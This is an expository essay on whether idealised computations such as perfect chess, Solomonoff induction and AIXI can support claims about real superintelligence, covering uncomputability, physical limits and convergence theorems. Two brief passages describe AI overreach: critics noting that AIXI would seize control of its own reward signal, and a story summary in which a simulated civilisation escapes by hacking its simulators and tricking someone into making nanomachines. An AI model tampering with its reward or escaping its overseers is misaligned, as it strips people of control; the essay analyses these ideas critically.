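# Whether intuition can justify beliefs about the real-world power of computations that no machine could run

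## Which idealised computations are at issue, and why can no machine run them?

An idealised computation is a precisely specified procedure studied without regard to whether any machine could run it. Computer scientists use such procedures to define exactly what it would mean to solve a problem. Some writers on artificial intelligence also use them as premises in arguments about superintelligence, a machine whose intellectual abilities greatly exceed those of humans in nearly every field. They begin with a reasoner that tests every possible program against its data, note how much it would learn from a few observations, and conclude that a sufficiently advanced real machine would also learn a great deal from very little data.

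The argument goes from a premise about something nobody can run to a conclusion about something somebody might build. A theorem, a measurement, or an analogy with another idealised model that turned out well could connect the two. Without one of these, the argument relies on an intuition, which is a judgement that seems true to a person who cannot give the steps that lead to it. How strongly an intuition can support the conclusion depends partly on how much the idealised computation differs from anything physical, which varies a good deal.

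### Perfect chess

Chess is the easiest case. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play the game without error. It starts from a position and lists every legal move, every reply to each move, every answer to each reply, and so on to the end of the game. Every line of play ends, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The procedure marks each final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won, and then works backward. A position with White to move takes the highest value among the positions White can reach from it, and a position with Black to move takes the lowest value among those Black can reach. The procedure then chooses a move that leads to the best value the player can force.

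Shannon also estimated how long an exhaustive search of chess would take. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly $10^3$ possibilities, and 40 such pairs give $10^{120}$ lines of play. At one line per microsecond, he wrote, a machine would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. This greatly understates the time, which works out to about $3 \times 10^{106}$ years. He then turned to programs that look a few moves ahead and estimate the rest, and the practical history of computer chess begins with that approach.

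Unbounded analysis means working out how a program would behave if computing power were unlimited. The central example in the encyclopedia entry *Unbounded analysis* is Shannon's perfect chess, an "unbounded solution" known decades before anyone had a strong chess program that could run.

### Solomonoff induction

Most problems, unlike chess, do not come with written rules. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to define well. The problem of predicting what comes next in a stream of data has had a definition since the 1960s. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed assigning probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the programs that produce them.

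Solomonoff induction represents the data so far as a string of zeros and ones and calculates a probability for the next symbol. It uses every program whose output begins with that string, giving each program a weight and checking which symbol it prints next. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can execute any program and never runs out of memory.

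The weights come from imagining that someone writes programs by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of 10 bits then turns up with probability $2^{-10}$, or one in 1,024, and each further bit halves the figure. These starting weights are the universal prior. In Hutter's notation they give a string $x$ the probability

$$\xi(x) \;=\; \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $\xi(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$, $U$ is the universal Turing machine, $p$ is a program and $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. The condition $U(p)=x*$ picks out the programs whose output starts with $x$, whatever follows, and $\sum$ adds up their weights. A program counts only up to the bit at which it has produced $x$, so idle extra bits do not enter the sum. The predicted probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$.

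Suppose, for example, that only three programs fit the data, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits, and that the two shorter ones print 1 next while the longest prints 0. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1, so the probability of a 1 is 40/41, or about 98 per cent. The 15-bit program continues to have a small influence on the prediction until the data contradict it.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so its complexity is about a million bits. The shortest program for $x$ contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to the sum above, so $\xi(x)$ is at least that large, and strings with a short description start out with a high probability. The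 choice of programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one language to another.

### AIXI

Solomonoff induction only watches. Marcus Hutter's AIXI also acts. It deals with its surroundings in cycles: in each one it performs an action, such as moving a limb, and receives an observation, such as a camera image, together with a number called the reward. The whole history of actions, observations and rewards goes in, along with a fixed length of life, and the next action comes out. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the rule for choosing it in a single line:

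$$a_k \;=\; \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,(r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The current cycle is $k$ and the last is $m$. The letters $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for action, observation and reward, and their subscripts give the cycle number. Each $q$ is a program that could be the agent's environment, which takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. As before, $U$ is the universal Turing machine and $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$.

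The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all environments that would return exactly these observations and rewards in response to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. These include the observations and rewards AIXI has already received, so any environment that contradicts the history is excluded. The bracket holds the total reward still to come. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over what the environment might return, each "max" selects the best action, and "arg max" gives the action that achieves the maximum. Perfect chess has the same alternating structure, except that it takes the lowest value over the opponent's replies instead of a weighted average over the environment's.

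Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. His claim rests on optimality theorems and on a definition of intelligence that uses the same weights as AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, also treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence.

### Uncomputable

No machine can run Solomonoff induction, however large it is or however long it runs. The sum for $\xi(x)$ covers every program whose output begins with $x$. Some programs print $x$ at once, some print it after a quadrillion steps, and some run forever and print nothing. Computing the sum exactly would require knowing which of the programs that have not yet printed $x$ never will.

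Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can solve the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose that a program H could always decide it. Then one could write a program D that runs H on D's own text. If H returns "stops", D loops for ever, and if H returns "loops", D stops at once. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H exists. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable for a similar reason, because a program shorter than the best one found so far may still be running.

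A hypercomputer is an imagined machine that could answer these questions. In *Hypercomputer*, Yudkowsky (2016) considers it "exceptionally unlikely" that the physical universe contains one.

An ordinary computer can still approach $\xi(x)$. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $n$ steps each, adds the weights of those that have printed $x$, and starts again with a larger $n$. The total never falls and climbs towards the true value, but there is no way to tell from it how much is still missing. Kolmogorov complexity can be approached in the same way, but from above. A quantity that a computer can approach through successive revisions is called "limit computable". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that Solomonoff's probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, are limit computable. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*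 (2015), anything beyond this level requires some form of hypercomputer.

Hutter described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that by default it is not. One reason is that two actions can have exactly the same value. Increasingly accurate estimates can then keep switching which action is ahead, so the choice may never settle. Leike and Hutter also showed that a version that accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best is limit computable. So one can approach a near-optimal AIXI in principle, though with no guarantee about when the answer will be good.

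Quantum computers do not change this. As Grabowska and Gunia (2024) explain in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, an ordinary Turing machine can simulate any quantum computation, though perhaps far more slowly, so the two can compute the same things. Measuring $n$ quantum bits yields at most $n$ ordinary bits, so nobody can read unlimited information out of a quantum state either. The advantage of quantum computers is a large gain in speed on particular problems. Grabowska and Gunia blur the difference between slow and impossible when they write that factoring whole numbers was impossible in finite time before Peter Shor's quantum algorithm of 1994. Trying every possible divisor always finishes eventually, although it takes extremely long for large numbers.

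### Computable, but too large for the universe

A computation can be finite and still ask for more than physics allows. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), estimated how much that is. A theorem of quantum mechanics limits a system with energy $E$ to at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ elementary operations per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd took the energy of all the matter within the cosmic horizon, which is its density $\rho$ times $c^2$ times a volume of about $(ct)^3$, with $c$ the speed of light and $t$ the age of the universe. Multiplying the resulting rate by the age gives

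$$\text{operations} \;\approx\; \frac{\rho\, c^5 t^4}{\hbar} \;\approx\; 10^{120}$$

for a density of about $10^{-27}$ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about $10^{10}$ years. A similar argument from entropy limits the memory to about $10^{90}$ bits, leaving gravity aside. Lloyd dropped factors of up to about ten along the way, so the figures are good only as orders of magnitude. For comparison he put the work of all man-made computers over the two years before he wrote at no more than $10^{31}$ operations, erring on the high side. His limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics, so it binds quantum computers as well.

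Shannon's count of chess lines and Lloyd's count of the operations the universe can have performed since it began have the same exponent by coincidence. Following one line of play to its end takes many operations, so the full search would take more operations than Lloyd's total. Shannon's count was also low, because he stopped at 40 moves, when masters typically resign, and the procedure has to continue to checkmate.

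Solomonoff induction reaches the same limit with very short programs. A 400-bit program is about as long as fifty letters of plain text. Counting every string as a candidate, there are $2^{400}$ programs of that length, or about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$. Listing them at one operation each, without running any, would take more than twice Lloyd's total. Ten more bits make the list 1,024 times as long, so a universe with a thousand times the capacity of ours could list programs only about ten bits longer.

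Removing the halting problem does not make the procedure feasible. The procedure becomes computable if one cuts off every program after a set number of steps and ignores all programs above a set length. Hutter's computable variant of AIXI does this with $t$ steps and $l$ bits, but its running time grows as $t \cdot 2^l$, which is infeasible at $l = 400$. For practical purposes, then, a large enough finite computation is as impossible to run as one that needs a hypercomputer, so both count as unphysical computations. *Unphysically large finite computer*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes this point and adds that the finite version is preferable where there is one, because reasoning about infinite cases has mathematical pitfalls of its own.

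### Too expensive today

Other computations are physically possible and out of reach only because they are too expensive. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. Exhaustive search would gain little from this trend, because a fourfold fall in cost lets the same budget cover programs only two bits longer each year. Lloyd's $10^{31}$ operations would be enough to list all programs of about 103 bits.

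Which of these descriptions fits can depend on the procedure as much as on the problem. Shannon mentioned a second way to play perfect chess, using a dictionary that gives the right move for every possible position. He called it equally impractical and put its size at roughly $10^{43}$ entries, far fewer than the lines of play, because many lines pass through the same positions. At a hundred operations per entry, filling it in would take about $10^{45}$ operations, which is vastly more than all the computers in Lloyd's estimate had done but a tiny fraction of his limit for the universe. Perfect play may therefore be physically possible but beyond our resources, even though searching every line is physically impossible. No change of method could make exact Solomonoff induction possible, because Turing's proof rules out every procedure that would compute all the probabilities it requires.

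## How do these computations enter arguments about superintelligence?

Most arguments that lead from an idealised computation to a claim about real machines fit one pattern:

1. An ideal reasoner, given certain data, would achieve X.
2. A real superintelligence would be close enough to the ideal reasoner.
3. So a real superintelligence, given the same data, would achieve something like X.

Premise 1 can rest on proof because the ideal reasoner has an exact definition. *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2015) explains how such a proof works. Solomonoff induction runs every program, including one that simulates the mathematician Terence Tao in a room. Whenever the overall prediction is worse than the simulated Tao's, his program gains weight, so the total shortfall can never exceed an amount that depends on the length of his program. The proof works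 only for a reasoner that runs every program, which no real machine does, so it doesn't support premise 2. It also concerns total error over a long stream of data, and doesn't show that the reasoner would reach any particular conclusion from, say, three camera frames.

Premise 2, the closeness premise, claims both that the machine would come near the ideal by some measure and that being near by that measure is enough for X. The first claim can be true when the second is false. For example, a chess program that finds a perfect move 99 times in 100 is close to perfect play on average. But if its errors are independent, it has about a one-in-three chance of making at least one in 40 moves, and one error can lose the game. The main advocates of these arguments offer no proof of the closeness premise, and closeness is hard to measure because nobody can run the ideal for comparison. The premise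 usually rests on an intuition about what a superintelligence would be like.

Many appeals to an ideal don't need the closeness premise. People use idealised computations to show that a task is possible in principle, set an upper bound, clarify a confused concept or indicate a direction of improvement. They rely on the full argument when they use the ideal to estimate how powerful real machines will be.

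### *That Alien Message*

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) combines an upper bound with an estimate of power. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. The stars begin to change, one per second, each growing brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. People record the changes as bits for a month and a half, until the flickering stops for ten years. The 4,194,304 bits they have collected form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell.

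Physicists work out that the grid could be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits are enough to favour this theory over the main rival, and the fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expect. The senders are rather dim beings outside the simulation in which these humans live. The humans eventually break into the senders' computer network, send messages to laboratories that make the equivalent of proteins, and trick someone into mixing the vials that produce the first nanomachines. From the first attempts at conversation to that point, three days pass for the senders and half a billion years for the humans, a ratio of about 60 billion to one.

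Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence applying Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, to webcam images of a falling apple would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. Others have since disputed this. His support is the civilisation in the story. Given ten years to analyse each frame, he writes, "We would think of it." He adds that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it. This shows that people can invent a theory's mathematics before they have the data. The rest is a judgement about what very clever people would manage, and the story can't test it because its author decides which theory turns out to be right.

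Yudkowsky then brings in Solomonoff induction to answer people who object that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from finite data. He accepts the limit, stating that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it. By this standard, the first grid could single out one hypothesis from at most $2^{4{,}194{,}304}$ equally likely ones. To get everything out of the data, a reasoner with infinite computing power would simulate all universes with simple physics and look for those containing an Earth whose stars flicker in the observed order. Yudkowsky complains that people hear "bounded" and assume the bound must be modest, even though the power of a supernova is also bounded.

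This answers that objection, because the existence of a limit doesn't show that the limit is anywhere near human ability. But it doesn't support the claim about the apple, since machines could stay far below a very high limit. Yudkowsky suspects that they will. He would like to say that not even a Bayesian superintelligence will come remotely close to using its sensory data efficiently, and he holds back only because he doesn't trust himself to set limits on such minds. He would bet on it, though not at extreme odds.

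If the ideal is Solomonoff induction, that is a bet against the closeness premise. The story depends only on a much weaker claim, that a real superintelligence could match a civilisation of gifted humans with plenty of time. If a brain performs the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations per second, which is only a rough guess, ten years of thought by ten billion people comes to about $3 \times 10^{33}$ operations. That is a few hundred times Lloyd's figure for all the computers of his day over two years, and negligible beside his limit for the universe. So the civilisation's thinking is at least physically possible, unlike Solomonoff induction.

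### Possible in principle, and clearly defined

We can show that a task is possible in principle by proving that some idealised procedure completes it. Shannon did this for chess with exhaustive search, though Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play the game. And if no procedure would work with unlimited computing power, none will work with less. A proof that relies on exact Solomonoff induction, however, shows only that a hypercomputer could do the task. Claims about what an ordinary computer could do need a finite version of the procedure.

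People also use unbounded analysis to test whether they understand the problem they are trying to solve. Blaine, the enthusiast in the Arbital dialogue, holds that someone who can't say how to solve a problem even with infinite computing power is confused about what the work consists of. Shannon did know how to solve chess with infinite computing power. It still took another 47 years for the chess computer Deep Blue to beat the world champion, and programmers first needed new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Blaine concedes this, but claims that those 47 years could begin only once somebody knew what a solution would look like. Ashley, the sceptic, points out that any crank can say his program would be intelligent on a computer too large for anyone to build. Blaine answers that Solomonoff wrote down an exact procedure, about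 which one can prove theorems.

Asking for code that would work on an unlimited computer exposes gaps in a definition before anyone has built anything. Defenders of unbounded analysis illustrate this with an imaginary philosopher, who describes the ideal chess player as one that always picks the move of greatest "goodness" and gives goodness a Greek letter. A programmer who tries to build this player can write the code that displays the board and lists the legal moves, but not the code that calculates goodness. An exact definition also makes unwelcome consequences hard to deny. Nobody could claim to have meant something else when critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward signal.

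The same defenders list the method's pitfalls. Because nobody can run the program, mistakes that a trial would have revealed remain. An analyst can also remove the difficulty that needed study. For example, the problem might be how a machine could trust that a successor it designs will keep its goals. If the machine can simulate its successor exactly, the problem disappears, but the machine must then be larger than its successor, so every successor has to be weaker than its predecessor. An analyst can also hide the difficulty in an undefined term. An agent that might drop an anvil on its own head could include "the value of everything that changes or destroys my hardware" in its calculations, with no method of working out that value. The defenders regard a paper that was very easy to write as a warning sign of the last two mistakes.

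Some defenders go further and expect a simple program to behave superintelligently if it has enough computing power and meets several conditions. The program must pursue a reward signal and must not be asked to modify itself. Its environment must not also have unlimited computing power. A barrier must separate the program from its surroundings and let through only sensory data and commands for movement. These defenders acknowledge that if the barrier is removed, so that the program can damage its own hardware, nobody has a solution even with unlimited computing power.

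Real machines are part of the world they act on, so premise 1 is doubtful for them even before the question of closeness comes up. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it cannot represent itself, or another AIXI, as part of the world. They cite a recent extension of the theory meant to fix both problems.

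### A ceiling

To set an upper bound, one needs a proof that nothing can exceed it. Genewein and colleagues propose to bound superintelligence in this way, using AIXI. The alternative is to extrapolate from today's systems, at the risk that superintelligent machines turn out to be very different. They measure intelligence by the Legg-Hutter score, named after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the report's authors. The usual formula is

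$$\Upsilon(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the score of an agent $\pi$, and $\mu$ runs over all computable environments, each with its own rule for giving rewards. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward there. AIXI maximises this score because its formula uses the same weights.

The ceiling therefore applies to a weighted average. Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 10 bits and a complicated one of 20 bits, so that the simple one has 1,024 times the weight of the other. A specialist earns a reward of 1 in the complicated environment and nothing in the simple one, while a generalist earns one half in each. The generalist's score is about 512 times the specialist's, but someone living in the complicated environment would still be better off with the specialist.

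Genewein and colleagues state that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, and that a specialised system such as a large neural network may do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is sure to overtake it only as the tests widen towards all computable tasks. They also acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in this one. One could restrict the set of worlds or change the reference machine that determines the length of a program, but either change requires further assumptions.

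Even a correct upper limit on superintelligence is of little help in predicting what real systems will achieve. Genewein and colleagues include the speed of light in their list of limits, but nobody uses it to predict the speed of the next aircraft. They write that such limits do not easily allow predictions about particular abilities, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain, and may leave "quite some slack" above what real systems achieve. They define superintelligence by comparison with human experts. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

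They describe programs that approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve as they get more computing power, though the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. They also see some theoretical reasons to think that present methods of training large models could go a long way towards the limit, but call these reasons neither complete nor conclusive.

### A direction

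People who can never reach an ideal might still do better by moving towards it. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* argues for this with the analogy of an exact cake recipe that requires counting out half a cup of water one molecule at a time, about $4 \times 10^{24}$ molecules. A cook who uses a measuring cup instead gets a pretty good cake. Similarly, according to the tutorial, people who know the exact recipe for finding truth can look for an approximation that finishes in a practical amount of time.

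The shortcut works for the cake because a few drops more or less hardly matter and the cook can see how full the cup is. Neither condition holds for Solomonoff induction. A computer can approach its probabilities from below but can't calculate how far it still has to go, and copying one feature of the ideal can make a limited reasoner worse. In the Arbital dialogue, Ashley gives the example of a robot whose webcam may deliver about four gigabits per second. An unlimited reasoner would use all of that data, but she asks whether one might do better by forgetting more, and Blaine agrees that this makes sense when computing power is limited. Human vision seems to work that way. Ashley recalls that the retina sends out about 100 megabits per second and that later processing quickly cuts this to about one megabit per second.

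*Against strong bayesianism* uses a comic dialogue to question advice drawn from ideal Bayesian reasoning. Alice, trying to think more like an ideal Bayesian reasoner, proposes to consider every far-fetched hypothesis, make each one a description of the whole universe, and calculate her probabilities to as many digits as she can. She would also stop testing her ideas by making predictions in advance, because an ideal reasoner gains nothing from doing so. Bob, who recommended the ideal to her, rejects each proposal as impractical and falls back on common sense. The essay concludes that people rely mostly on intuition to turn the ideal into advice, and that each piece of advice would be better justified if it had to be defended without appealing to the ideal.

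In a comment on the essay, a reader replied that people can sometimes derive useful rules of thumb from Solomonoff induction, such as a preference for simple, mathematical hypotheses. This is compatible with the essay's position, since one can derive a rule this way and then test whether people or programs that follow it make better predictions.

### How powerful real machines will be

*Dreams of AIXI*, an example of the more ambitious use, argues that readers who accept AIXI as a useful model of intelligence "at the quantitative limits" should take seriously the Simulation Argument, the case that our world may be a computer simulation. But a model can be accurate at the limit and still be uninformative about machines far from it.

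In the Arbital dialogue, Blaine distinguishes Solomonoff induction from a superintelligence, calling it the predictive ability of something that "eats superintelligences like potato chips". He still thinks it is worth contemplating, because doing so reminds people that their data may contain far more information than they have noticed. He argues that anyone who says a machine could not extract that information is making a claim about which shortcuts to Solomonoff induction are computable.

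He is right about that, but anyone who says a machine could extract it is also making a claim about shortcuts, and whether a shortcut exists depends on the problem. The product of two large primes contains all the information needed to recover them, but nobody has published a fast way to do so on an ordinary computer. Sorting does have a shortcut. A hypercomputer could sort twenty names by trying all $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders, while an ordinary program can get the same result with fewer than a hundred comparisons. The brute-force solution is equally easy to describe for both problems, and the description doesn't help us tell which one has a shortcut.

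Sorting also bears on a deeper objection to the closeness premise. *Against strong bayesianism* describes a version of Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that consists of an enormous lookup table. If the table held the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe, Blockhead would act like a perfect superintelligence for a million years. But it wouldn't do anything like reasoning, and studying it would be a poor way to understand advanced AI. The essay makes the same argument about the ideal Bayesian, which simulates every possible universe and so may be a different type of thing from a machine that thinks. This is a good reason not to treat the ideal as a model of how real machines work. It doesn't show that their results must differ, since a sorting program works quite differently from the brute-force search and produces exactly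 the same results.

In 2010 several people argued about the value of such ideals on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. They were commenting on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post whose author feared that some of Yudkowsky's statements were putting people off the subject of threats to human survival. One commenter's list of hard-to-believe ideas included the idea that formal theory involving infinite or near-infinite computing power has anything to do with AI in the real world. The commenter allowed that such theory might be vaguely useful for computers the size of a galaxy.

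Someone replied that Turing's theories also involved infinite computing power, and had helped people build actual computers. One success doesn't show how often such theories prove useful, though. The critic answered that Turing's machines generally had infinite memory, not infinite processing power. A Turing machine performs one step at a time, so its programmer still has to choose the steps. With infinite processing power, nobody has to ask which hypotheses to consider, because one can "do them all".

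Choosing what to consider is a large part of building a real system. Genewein and colleagues note that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in nearly every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently. Solomonoff induction may therefore "simplify away", as defenders of unbounded analysis put it, the difficulty that most needs study.

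Another view in the thread was that a practical system could make the choice by starting from a model that works, extending it gradually, and keeping the parts that improve the predictions of interest. The reply was that a system that kept only what had already proved relevant might discard facts it would need later. For example, someone planning a journey with a bicycle and a map has no use for the fact that the word "car" refers to cars until they hear that a car is leaving at two o'clock.

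The critic's opening statement was too sweeping, as another reply made clear. Theorems about what even an unlimited computer cannot do are useful guides in practice. Programmers know from Turing's result on halting, for instance, not to attempt a program that can always predict whether another will crash. The critic then narrowed the complaint to the use of Solomonoff induction in arguments about what to expect from superintelligences, and to talk of searching through 3^^^3 proofs without effort. That number is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, in a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes.

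A defender responded that the post the critic had linked to was only an intuition pump, Daniel Dennett's term for a thought experiment meant to prompt a particular intuition. The defender said its point was that a fast and moderately bright intelligence could be dangerous, which fits *That Alien Message*. The critic compared this to using a Turing machine as an intuition pump about how much memory future computers will have. They will have far more than today's, but nothing close to an infinite amount. The critic was right that the model doesn't help estimate how much. Turing machines remained useful to computer science for decades, but people who needed to forecast memory sizes relied on measured trends in hardware.

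## What do the theorems about ideal reasoners prove?

The proofs behind premise 1, the claim about what an ideal reasoner would achieve, are strong for Solomonoff induction and much weaker for AIXI.

### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff showed in 1978 that his method's predictions approach the true probabilities whenever those probabilities are computable. Suppose that a source $\mu$ produces an unending string of zeros and ones. At step $t$, let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that the next symbol is 0, given everything so far, and let $\xi_t$ be the probability that Solomonoff induction assigns to it. Hutter gives the theorem in this form:

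$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\big[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

Here $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over the strings the source might produce, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. The inequality holds up to an additive constant. The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

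The proof is short for a source that always prints the same string $x$. Let $a_t$ be the probability that the method gave to the symbol that actually came at step $t$. The squared error is then $(1-a_t)^2$, which is never more than $-\tfrac12 \ln a_t$. Adding the logarithms over all steps amounts to multiplying the probabilities, and the product $a_1 a_2 a_3\ldots$ is the probability $\xi(x)$ that the method gave to the whole string at the start. That probability was at least $2^{-K(x)}$, the weight of the shortest program for $x$. So

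$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-a_t)^2 \;\le\; -\tfrac12 \ln \xi(x) \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(x)$$

The same idea works for random sources. The true source is one of the hypotheses and starts with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the method gives any data at least that fraction of their true probability. Game theorists call this condition a "grain of truth". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that convergence then needs no assumption that the future will resemble the past. The source may change its behaviour any number of times, provided that some hypothesis on the list describes the changes.

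For a source whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the total squared error over all time is at most $0.3466 \times 1{,}000$, or about 347. That is remarkable for an unending sequence, but it still allows a very slow start. A predictor that gives each symbol a probability of one half has a squared error of 0.25 per step, so it could continue for 1,386 steps before exceeding the bound. The middle term of the proof is a little stricter and allows 1,000 such steps.

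Some sources do take that long to learn. A 1,000-bit program can use 50 bits of instructions to print its other 950 bits, which are arbitrary, and then print zeros forever. There are $2^{950}$ such programs, and across all of them each new symbol in the first 950 steps is equally likely to be 0 or 1. No predictor, whatever its computing power, can average better than half right on those symbols. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of the first few observations. It still allows fast learning, because 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes, far less than a single photograph contains.

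Errors can also come late. Suppose a source prints a trillion zeros and then switches to ones. Its program is short, because "a trillion" has a short description, so the predictor's total error is small. But when the switch comes, the predictor will have seen a trillion zeros and will assign another zero a probability close to 1.

Hutter also proved a bound on mistakes for noisy sources, which nobody can predict perfectly. He compared Solomonoff induction with an informed predictor that knows the true probabilities. If the informed predictor makes $L$ errors on average, Solomonoff induction makes at most

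$$2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu) \;+\; 2\sqrt{L\,\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)}$$

more. Take the 1,000-bit source again, and let the informed predictor err one time in ten. Over ten million predictions the excess is at most about 54,000, or roughly half a per cent. Over 100,000 predictions it is at most about 6,650, or nearly 7 per cent. Over the first 1,000 predictions the formula allows about 1,900 extra errors, which is more than the number of predictions, so it rules nothing out.

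Another result about prediction is Pareto optimality, which means that no other predictor does at least as well on every source and better on some. A Pareto-optimal predictor can still do worse than a specialist on the source that matters. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* acknowledges that it is easy to find a predictor better suited to one particular source. Giving that source more weight at the start achieves this, but probably makes predictions worse on other sources.

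### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues call this "the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal". The theorem is close to true by definition, because Hutter built AIXI to choose the action with the highest expected reward under those same weights. Any agent that maximises expected reward by its own probabilities is optimal in this sense, including a gambler who is certain that red always follows black and bets accordingly.

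AIXI differs from the gambler in its prior, so the case for AIXI depends on the case for that prior. Hutter acknowledged this in 2003. He listed "optimality by construction" as one way to defend AIXI and compared it with a standard problem about slot machines with unknown odds. Statisticians often assume at first that all odds are equally likely, work out the best strategy on that assumption, and call the result optimal. Hutter also made a stronger claim, that no program could solve problems or learn significantly faster than AIXI, which he expected to be true but did not present as a theorem.

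AIXI has no general guarantee like the convergence bound, because no agent can eventually do about as well in every environment as an agent that knew its environment from the start. Hutter showed this with a simple example. In one world, pressing button 0 leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and pressing button 1 leads to a reward of 0 in every later cycle. In a second world, the rewards are swapped. An agent that must press a button in its first cycle, without evidence about which world it is in, will receive no reward in any later cycle in one of the two worlds. More computing power does not help, because the agent's data do not show which world it is in.

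Another of Hutter's examples resembles guessing a password. One of $N$ possible outputs is correct, and the agent learns only whether each guess was right. Whatever order it guesses in, one password comes last, after $N-1$ failures. A password of 40 random bits can take about a trillion attempts. The worst-case error for prediction grows in proportion to the complexity of the source, but here it grows as 2 to the power of the complexity. Hutter concluded that no useful bound for agents can depend on complexity alone.

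He also noted that the search would be shorter if the agent had already seen enough information about its environment, in any form. The complexity that remains may then be only a few bits, which would make the bound small. Someone who has found the password on a slip of paper, for example, needs only one attempt. No amount of thinking could replace that information, for real machines or ideal ones. Genewein and colleagues include incomplete knowledge and the finite precision of measurements among the fundamental limits on superintelligence. They add that experiments that can't be simulated accurately enough must run at the speed of the physical world.

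AIXI has a further difficulty that Solomonoff induction does not. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Hutter proved that AIXI's predictions converge for the actions it takes. He recognised that choosing well also requires accurate predictions about the actions it does not take, which the proof does not cover.

### The choice of machine

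The universal prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which in practice means the choice of programming language. The usual reply is that, by the invariance theorem, switching languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other.

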